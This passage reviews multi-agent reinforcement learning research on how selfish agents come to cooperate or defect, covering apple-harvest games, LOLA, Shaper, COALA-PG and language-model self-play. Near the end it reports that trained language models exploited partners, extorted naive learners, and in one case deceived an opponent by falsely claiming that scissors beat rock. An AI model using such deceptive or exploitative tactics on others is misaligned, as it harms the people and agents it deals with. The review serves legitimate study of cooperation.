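In Commons Harvest, the threshold is between 0.29 and 0.33. At 0.46, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, which suggests that only some runs had recovered. By 0.29, all five runs had recovered.

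In Clean Up, Willis and colleagues put the threshold between 0.25 and 0.29, but this estimate is less certain because it depends on their significance cut-off of 0.1. The result at 0.29 was worse than the best result with a p-value of 0.06, so the more common cut-off of 0.05 would have given the same threshold as in Commons Harvest. Guo and colleagues' agents also did best in Clean Up when they kept a quarter of their reward, which corresponds to a weight of 0.5 in a group of seven.

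Sharing also changed how the agents divided the work in Clean Up. Before, three agents would clean the river at the start of an episode, then leave to eat apples until pollution stopped new ones from growing. Afterwards, one agent cleaned full time and ate no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others earned by eating them.

The earlier formula for overharvesting helps explain these thresholds. In that formula, when an agent takes an apple, the group loses k future apples and the harvester loses k/n. Sharing rewards doesn't change the harvester's loss, but it leaves the harvester only a fraction s of the apple, so taking the apple benefits the harvester when s > k/n. For seven agents, a threshold between 0.29 and 0.33 corresponds to a k of about 2.0 to 2.3.

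Under the same formula, fully selfish agents will hold back only if the group is smaller than k. Groups of three and four should therefore have overharvested, but they didn't. This is probably because they started from restraint, whereas the agents in the sharing experiment started from collapse. Sparing an apple is worth more when the others will let the patch recover. If this explanation is right, the smaller groups may have more than one equilibrium, and which one they reach depends partly on how they began.

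Another experiment by Willis and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They put agents that had learned to harvest alone straight into a group of seven. These agents learned to cooperate when s was slightly above the threshold range, though more slowly than at the threshold. With fully selfish rewards, they still failed to cooperate.

### Whether defection always pays in Commons Harvest

Willis and colleagues built a Schelling diagram for Commons Harvest to check that overharvesting benefits the agent that does it. The defectors came from fully selfish training and usually ate the last apple in a patch. The cooperators had trained at the threshold and held back more. An agent always got more reward as a defector, however many of the other six cooperated, while the group's total reward rose with every additional cooperator. The 2017 experiments lacked this comparison between greedy and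 careful harvesters, and the result supports the view that overharvesting serves an agent's own interest.

Guo and colleagues got a different result on their open harvest map. An agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, but better by defecting if some of them defected. These payoffs match a Stag Hunt, in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium. A single defector could ruin the harvest by eating the last apples, so it probably lost much of its own future reward too. The cooperators, which had trained with a full team reward, left more apples in each patch and tended to hold back even when a defector was present.

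Both results may be correct for the policies each team compared. It is fairly clear that a selfish agent should overharvest when others do, but much less clear that it should when others harvest carefully. Finding the best policy in the second case would require running the best-response test in a group of careful harvesters.

### The mushroom that selfish agents should have eaten

Willis and colleagues' third game, Externality Mushrooms, has a different outcome. Five agents walk around a map eating mushrooms. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, divided equally among all five, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3, divided among the other four, and eating an orange one destroys red mushrooms. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

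Selfish agents that trained directly in this game ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, each taking 1 for itself instead of giving 2 to the group. When Willis and colleagues compared policies, they found that an agent generally earned more for itself by switching to a policy that ate more green mushrooms, even though the agents' behaviour looks like a typical social dilemma.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that eating one mushroom starts a chain of m mushrooms of the same colour, including the first, and that all five agents are equally likely to eat each later one. Ignoring discounting, an agent that starts a red chain gets 1 at once and can expect to eat a fifth of the rest, for a total of 1 + (m − 1)/5. An agent that starts a green chain gets 0.4 from every mushroom in it, or 0.4m. Starting a green chain therefore earns the agent more if the chain is longer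 than four mushrooms.

Most of the return from the green chain comes later, when other agents eat mushrooms that grew because of the first one. A learner has to connect those rewards with a choice it made many steps earlier. Willis and colleagues conclude that PPO could not do this when training started with five agents.

The curriculum solved the problem. A lone agent gets 2 from a green mushroom and 1 from a red one, so it can easily learn to prefer green. With two agents, the immediate rewards are equal. With three or more, green gives the smaller immediate reward, but by then the agents are in the habit of eating it and can experience its later benefits. They kept eating more green mushrooms as the group grew to five, even though their rewards were still selfish.

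Here, selfish agents clearly acted against their own interest because of how they learned. Willis and colleagues' explanation, a failure of credit assignment over time, fits the delay in the rewards and the success of the curriculum. The curriculum may also have helped by giving the agents better starting policies and co-players that already ate green mushrooms, but those too are effects of training.

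In Commons Harvest, the same curriculum taught the agents restraint before they had any competitors, but it did not prevent the collapse. This makes it less likely that the collapse happened because the agents never discovered the benefits of restraint.

Once the agents had learned to eat green mushrooms, sharing rewards did not help and slightly lowered the group's total. In Guo and colleagues' version of the game, where mushrooms grow back by somewhat different rules, sharing raised the average return from 232 to as much as 415. This may be because their agents had not gone through a curriculum. With a full team reward, a green mushroom brings the group 2 at once, so an agent can learn that it beats a red one without having to learn about any delayed benefit. An improvement under a team reward can therefore mean that selfish agents were making a mistake, and doesn't prove that their interests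 conflicted.

### Learning problems that remain when interests agree

Even with a team reward, seven agents in Commons Harvest together collected fewer apples than one agent had collected alone. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have earned more if one had followed the lone agent's policy while the other six stood in an empty corner. Since every agent received the same reward, none had a selfish reason to get in the way. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of coordinating independent learners.

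One of the five Clean Up runs also became unstable when the agents kept very little of their own reward. Credit is easier to assign when agents keep more of their own reward, which may be why those trained without a curriculum did best at the threshold rather than with a team reward.

These problems affect what the self-interest level measures. Willis and colleagues count a group as fully cooperative if it does as well as agents trained with a team reward, but in Commons Harvest those agents harvested well below the best possible amount. The threshold of 0.29 to 0.33 is therefore the amount of sharing these learners needed to reach their own best result. Agents that coordinated better might need to share more or less.

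## Experiments with agents that account for each other's learning

LOLA, the method of Foerster and colleagues, makes an agent account for how its behaviour affects what the others learn, without changing its selfish reward. Neither a team reward nor a centralised critic makes an agent account for this.

### How LOLA anticipates the other agent's next update

A naive learner changes its parameters θ¹ to raise its return V¹(θ¹, θ²), as if the other agent's parameters θ² would stay the same. A LOLA learner tries to raise the return it will get after the other agent's next update, Δθ²:

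V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner with step size η. Writing ∇₁ and ∇₂ for gradients over θ¹ and θ², its update is

Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

If this update is small, then

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

The last term is what agent 1 gains or loses from agent 2's update. Agent 1 can influence it, because what agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 plays. Taking the gradient over θ¹, and holding ∇₂V¹ fixed as Foerster and colleagues do, gives the LOLA rule:

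θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The first two terms on the right are the naive update. In the third term, ∇₁∇₂V² measures how changing agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns, and ∇₂V¹ measures how much agent 1 benefits when agent 2's policy changes.

A small example shows the effect. In the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues use, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose agent 2 cooperates at random in 20 per cent of rounds. Agent 1 cooperates with probability p after agent 2 has cooperated and q after agent 2 has defected, and p and q start equal. With η = 0.1 and long-run average payoffs, agent 1's gradients are as follows.

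| Probability | Naive gradient | LOLA's extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (after cooperation) | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| q (after defection) | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

A naive learner lowers both p and q, which leads to constant defection, while a LOLA learner lowers q but raises p, which leads towards tit-for-tat. The LOLA learner accepts a small loss now because rewarding agent 2's cooperation makes agent 2 learn to cooperate more.

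The extra term has no effect for an agent that can't respond to the past. If agent 1 cooperates with the same probability whatever happened before, cooperating always lowers agent 2's payoff by 1. Agent 1 then can't influence the direction of agent 2's learning, so ∇₁∇₂V² is zero and LOLA learns to defect just as a naive learner does. LOLA might therefore achieve little for agents without memory, like those in the original apple games, except where the map shows what others have done.

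### Fifty runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times with each learning rule. With exact gradients, which involve no sampling error or random exploration, naive pairs still averaged −1.98 per step, almost the −2 that agents get when both always defect. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06, close to the −1 that agents get when both always cooperate.

When the agents had to estimate their gradients from batches of 4,000 sampled games, naive pairs again averaged −1.98, while LOLA pairs fell slightly to −1.17. Noise in the estimates thus made LOLA somewhat less reliable.

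Foerster and colleagues also report that agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time for LOLA with exact gradients and about 21 per cent for naive learners. The second figure is hard to take literally, because if a fifth of naive pairs had cooperated through tit-for-tat, their average payoff would have been about −1.8. The measure probably includes partial matches, such as constant defection, which matches tit-for-tat after the other player defects, so the average payoffs are better evidence.

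### Which learning rule a selfish designer should choose

Choosing a learning rule can be treated as a move in a game between two designers, each of whom cares only about their own agent's return. Foerster and colleagues paired the rules with each other, using exact gradients, and got these average returns, with agent 1's listed first.

| | Agent 2 naive | Agent 2 LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
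| Agent 1 LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

A designer who switches from naive learning to LOLA gains 0.71 per step if the other agent is naive and 0.50 if it uses LOLA, so LOLA is the better choice in both cases. This selfish choice also benefits the other side, unlike defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

Naive learning is the worse choice for a self-interested agent, at least in this game and with these alternatives. At each step, the naive learner correctly calculates which change would raise its return against the other agent's current policy. It does badly because those changes teach the other agent to defect.

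Two learning algorithms are in equilibrium if neither designer would gain by switching to a different one. Foerster and colleagues mention an earlier version of this idea, Brafman and Tennenholtz's "efficient learning equilibrium", whose algorithm has to compute and list all the Nash equilibria of a game. LOLA doesn't need such a list, but it comes with no proof that two LOLA learners are in equilibrium.

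Foerster and colleagues tried to exploit LOLA with an agent that assumes its opponent uses LOLA and looks ahead on that basis. Against an ordinary LOLA learner, this agent got −1.17, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA got. In a tournament with four older learning methods, LOLA had the highest average return in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

These comparisons leave out most possible learning rules, much as the payoff matrix for Gathering left out most policies. Foerster and colleagues acknowledged that a method with a wider search might exploit LOLA. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports that a later method, M-FOS, has outperformed LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. LOLA calculates how to influence a single update by its co-player, while M-FOS learns from experience how to influence many. The table is therefore strong evidence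 against naive learning, but weaker evidence that selfish designers would settle on LOLA.

### The Coin Game

Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich call Coins. A player who takes a coin of the other player's colour gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. The agents used recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier steps, and estimated their gradients from sampled games. Over ten training runs, naive learners collected coins regardless of colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour.

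Each coin collected adds 1 to the pair's combined score if its colour matches the collecting agent's and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. At 50 per cent matching coins, the pair gains nothing on average. The LOLA agents' 80 per cent works out to an average gain of 0.6 points per coin, out of a possible 1, so they cooperated well but far from perfectly.

In this version of LOLA, each agent could read the other's exact network parameters during training. When Foerster and colleagues instead had the agents estimate each other's policies from observed behaviour, the share of matching coins fell to about 60 per cent, which is worth only 0.2 points per coin. Much of LOLA's advantage in this game therefore depended on information that competing agents would not normally have.

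The Coin Game may also be an easier test of reciprocity than it seems. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) found that the current screen often shows who has behaved well. Lerer and Peysakhovich had argued that it doesn't, and that agents therefore need memory to sustain cooperation. But if both agents and a coin are on the same square, for example, both agents almost certainly went for the same coin and a new one appeared on top of them, so at least one was taking the wrong colour. In Khan, Willi and colleagues' version of the game, an agent without memory influenced naive learners to its own advantage about as well as one with memory.

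### A partner built to reciprocate

Lerer and Peysakhovich's form of tit-for-tat achieves cooperation without LOLA's calculations. They trained one pair of policies to maximise the players' combined reward and another pair selfishly, then wrote the rule for switching between them by hand. To judge a partner's move, their agent simulates the game many times from that point, half with the actual move and half with the cooperative one, and compares the partner's expected reward in the two cases.

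Because the agent judged moves by their value, it tolerated harmless differences. Two of these agents earned an average of 63 points each in Coins, compared with 68 for unconditional cooperators and 2 for selfishly trained agents. A version that retaliated permanently after any action that differed from its own cooperative policy also earned only 2, because partners can cooperate in more than one way.

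The same method worked in a modified game of Pong, in which a player who scored gained 1 and the other player lost 2. Selfish pairs averaged −7 each, while reciprocating pairs averaged −2, close to the −1 of cooperative pairs, who gently hit the ball back and forth.

In Coins, the reciprocating agent taught a new selfish learner to cooperate, and also earned more with that learner than a selfish agent would have in its place. A designer who cares only about one agent's score may therefore do better by building it to reciprocate than by training it selfishly. Two selfish learners starting from scratch would have to discover reciprocity themselves.

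This approach is also demanding, because the agent must know its partner's rewards and be able to simulate the game, and the designers must decide in advance what counts as cooperation.

### When influence becomes extortion

LOLA assumes that the other agent learns naively, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. It looks only one update ahead. A learner that accounts for more of its partner's future updates can also make the partner cooperate while cooperating less itself, which game theorists call extortion.

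In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. An agent can extort its partner in this game by cooperating 60 per cent of the time after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. A partner that always cooperates then averages 0.2 per round, and one that always defects averages 0. The partner therefore does best by cooperating, although the extorting agent then averages 1.4.

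Khan and colleagues developed Shaper, a method for learning this kind of influence without access to the other agent's parameters. Shaper plays a series of games against a naive learner that updates after each one. Its recurrent network keeps its memory between games, so it can follow how the learner changes. Shaper updates its own parameters only after the whole series, to increase its total return. Giving up reward in an early game can therefore increase that total if it teaches the learner to act in ways that earn Shaper more later.

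In a finite repeated prisoner's dilemma with Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, Shaper averaged −0.1 per step and its naive partner −2.8. Two naive learners playing each other got −2 each. A competent self-interested agent would not have accepted −2.8, because always defecting would have guaranteed it at least −2. Naive learning led the partner to cooperate far too much for its own good, so the mistakes of naive learners don't always push them towards defection.

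Influence led to a better outcome in a more complicated game. In "IPD in the Matrix", two agents with a limited view move around a grid collecting cooperate and defect coins. When one hits the other with a beam, both receive payoffs from a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's mix of coins determines its probability of cooperating. The table shows average rewards per episode over 100 runs.

| First agent | First agent's reward | Naive partner's reward |
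|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolutionary search | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| Naive agent, already trained and then fixed | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Naive agent, learning at the same time | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The fixed naive agent, which serves as a control, already knew how to play, but its partner learned to do little better than an agent in an ordinary naive pair. Shaper's experience of the game therefore can't explain the high rewards by itself.

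Shaper influenced its partner partly by rewarding good behaviour and partly by restricting the partner's choices. Early in the series it picked up nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins, which left its partner mostly cooperate coins to learn with. Shaper still reached mutual benefit while acting selfishly, but this method differs from tit-for-tat and wouldn't be available in games where an agent can't control what its partner picks up.

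### Why learning-aware agents need naive partners

In all of these Shaper experiments, only one agent anticipates the other's learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* examines what happens when both agents do, using the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the extortion example. Like Shaper, its learning-aware agents maximise their return over a sequence of games during which naive co-players learn.

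These agents learned to extort naive learners. When two of the extorting agents were then paired and trained further, they learned to cooperate. The 60 per cent example helps explain why. If both agents play that strategy, cooperation soon dies out and both get almost nothing. But each agent's extortion gives the other a reason to cooperate more, because an agent that makes an extra cooperative move gives up 1 and has a 60 per cent chance of getting 2 back.

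Agents that trained only with other learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other, while those in groups that also included naive learners came to cooperate. Learning-aware agents didn't change their parameters during a sequence of games, so in groups made up only of them, no agent could observe its behaviour affecting what others learned. Naive learners did change theirs, which made the effect visible. Anticipating other agents' learning is therefore not enough by itself, because an agent also needs training partners that let it learn how influencing them benefits it.

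The same paper uses this mechanism to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the other LOLA agent's current policy. If it looks only a few updates ahead, the simulated learner stays close to the real opponent, and the pair learns to cooperate. With many updates, the simulated learner moves too far from the real opponent, so both agents try to extort a learner that neither is facing, and they get low returns. The researchers checked this by freezing a LOLA policy trained with 20 look-ahead updates and training a new naive learner against it. The frozen policy extorted the new learner, which an agent that always defected could not have done.

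Agents that try to influence a naive learner must also assign credit correctly across games. A naive learner usually updates from a batch of games played in parallel. If the batch has 100 games, one cooperative move in one of them changes the update by only about a hundredth as much as it would alone. But the partner then plays all 100 of its next games with the updated policy, so the total benefit isn't small. The new learning rule, COALA-PG, counts the benefit in all the later games. Training the same networks with M-FOS, which is also designed to influence other agents' learning but gave too much weight to the current game, led the whole group to defect.

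This paper also includes the experiment closest to the apple games. It uses CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of the river-cleaning game Clean Up, in which agents can free-ride on each other's cleaning and zap each other, freezing the victim for a while. In mixed training groups, COALA-PG agents zapped each other less, shared the cleaning more evenly and earned more than agents trained with the other methods tested, even though their rewards were selfish.

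COALA-PG agents trained only against naive agents left most of the cleaning to their partners. The naive agents still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the other methods, because there was less zapping and pollution. These results come from five runs with two players. In a group of twelve harvesters, one agent would have less influence over the others and would share any benefit of their restraint with the whole group, so cooperation may be much harder to reach this way.

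### Cooperation from ordinary training with varied partners

Weis and colleagues used no special learning rule. Their independent learners remembered the whole 100-round game. They played half of their games against each other and half against fixed players, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. Each fixed player had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, in the same format as Foerster and colleagues' policies.

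The experiments used two learning methods. The first was A2C, a standard actor-critic method. The second, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts its choice towards actions with higher predicted returns. The network's training started with 200,000 games between random fixed players, followed by 30 phases of play and retraining.

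With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs. They are unlikely to have learned this directly from the fixed players. If those players had responded only to the learner's last move, about one in eight would have reciprocated enough to make cooperation worthwhile under these payoffs. The actual players also responded to their own last move, so the true share may differ, but most random players do not play tit-for-tat.

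Weis and colleagues traced the process with separate experiments:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed players. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to a good response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, since an opponent that adapts during a game can be led into cooperating on unfair terms.
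3. They paired two of the extorting agents and continued training. Each drew the other towards cooperation within a game, and further training strengthened this tendency.

An agent that adapts during a game therefore plays the same role as the naive learner in the earlier experiments. Its parameters don't change during the game, but its behaviour does in response to its opponent, so the opponent can learn to influence it.

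The results were less stable with A2C. Extorting agents trained with A2C got about 1.25 per round from the frozen agent, compared with about 0.9 for those trained with predictive policy improvement. When two A2C extorters met, they first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. The last step from extortion to cooperation therefore depends partly on the learning method.

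Two further experiments removed parts of the set-up, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, agents trained only against another learner. This experiment is less informative than the other about predictive policy improvement, because Weis and colleagues also replaced that method's initial training data with random actions.

In the other experiment, the agents trained with the full mixture of opponents but were told at the start of each game whom they faced. If the opponent was a fixed player, they also received the exact probabilities with which it chose its actions. The rewards and learning methods also stayed the same, yet the learners defected against each other. Weis and colleagues conclude that having to work out whom they faced was critical to the agents' cooperation. This agrees with Baker's results for randomly shared rewards.

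Weis and colleagues' experiments don't rule out another possible explanation, because hiding the opponent's identity changes an agent's incentives as well as what it learns. In a game of exactly 100 rounds, backward induction gives two players who know each other to be selfish no reason to cooperate. Uncertainty about the opponent can give them one, and telling the agents whom they faced removed that uncertainty. Weis and colleagues think 100 rounds is long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, in which case backward induction would matter little. Ending the games at random would test this.

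Either way, the experiment shows that selfish independent learners can learn to cooperate without shared rewards, access to each other's parameters or a rule like LOLA. When they trained only against each other, they defected at least partly because of who their training partners were.

### Language models trained on their own rewards

Language models learn from human writing before any reinforcement learning, so one might expect them to start with some habit of cooperation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether that habit survives training on a selfish reward. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by having each play against itself in three two-player games, updating each side only on its own reward.

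The first game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and the moves relabelled A and B so that the models couldn't recall advice about it. In the second, Split No-Comm, players divided hats, books and balls that they might value differently, and each did best overall if items went to whoever valued them more. In the third, Trust-and-Split, players divided coins after exchanging messages. Each player had a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand made every coin worth 10 to its holder instead of 1.

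Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated more at first but lost that cooperation as training went on. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands, but this was not enough to produce a fair division because each then claimed all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then added a term to the update, using a method called Advantage Alignment. An agent's advantage at step t, Aₜ, measures how much better things turned out for it than average. In ordinary training, agent 1 becomes more likely to repeat an action if its own advantage A¹ₜ is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A¹ₜ with

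A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …)

where β sets the strength of the new term. If agent 1 has recently done well, the sum in brackets is positive, and agent 1 learns to favour actions that also help agent 2. If it has recently done badly, the sum is negative, and it learns to favour actions that hurt agent 2. The result resembles tit-for-tat. The method is much cheaper than LOLA, whose computing cost rises with the square of the number of parameters.

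The next table shows the average reward per round when trained Qwen models played against themselves. The agent buffer is a store of earlier versions of the model, used as additional opponents. The group baseline compares games that share the same random events, which makes the effect of the players' actions easier to see.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
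| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the agent buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the new term, every run became greedy, even though the models still trained against their earlier selves. Weis and colleagues, by contrast, found that varied opponents are enough. The results may differ because earlier versions of one model probably vary much less than players with randomly chosen strategies, and few of them may punish or reward anyone. Variety seems to help only if it gives an agent a reason to adapt to its opponent.

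Advantage Alignment's update includes a term that uses agent 2's advantage. The term is derived from a selfish objective, on the assumption that the other agent tends to choose actions it expects to bring it high reward, but a sceptic could object that it builds in concern for the other agent. Piche and colleagues used a best-response test to check whether cooperation serves the agents' own interests. They froze the trained agents and trained a new model against them in Trust-and-Split on its own reward alone. Over eight runs, the new model learned to cooperate and found no way to get more reward by exploiting them.

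When a new model trained against a frozen opponent, the much larger GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort, it learned to exploit that opponent, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B did not reciprocate, whereas the same selfish training produced cooperation with a partner that did.

The method has several weaknesses. Each agent's training uses the other agent's advantage estimates, which competing companies would be unlikely to share. Two of eight runs still ended in greedy play. The successful results all come from small Qwen models. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo, a model from another family, all three runs broke down into malformed text. The trained agents also exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1 in Trust-and-Split.

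Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same defection in a smaller model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. Pairs trained independently in the repeated prisoner's dilemma earned 1.00 each per round, the payoff for mutual defection. They then replaced one agent with a shaper, which saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after its partner had learned from five successive sets of games. The shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10. Like the agents Shaper exploited, the partner would have done better by always defecting. Giving one agent the extra information without the longer-term objective did not produce this result.

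In this game, shaping replaced mutual defection with exploitation. The pair cooperated only when Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation, so this result can't show what a selfish shaper would do. They changed no payoffs in Stag Hunt. Without a shaper, nine in ten pairs ended up hunting hare, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, every pair learned to hunt stag, and both agents earned about 3.96.

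The payoffs explain the difference. A selfish agent that can influence its partner's learning earns most in the prisoner's dilemma when only its partner cooperates, but in Stag Hunt it earns most when both cooperate. If the payoffs for sparing the last apple in a patch are closer to those of Stag Hunt, as some measurements from the harvest games suggest, such an agent would have good reason to teach its neighbours restraint. It would have to teach all of them, though, because a single greedy neighbour can eat the last apple.
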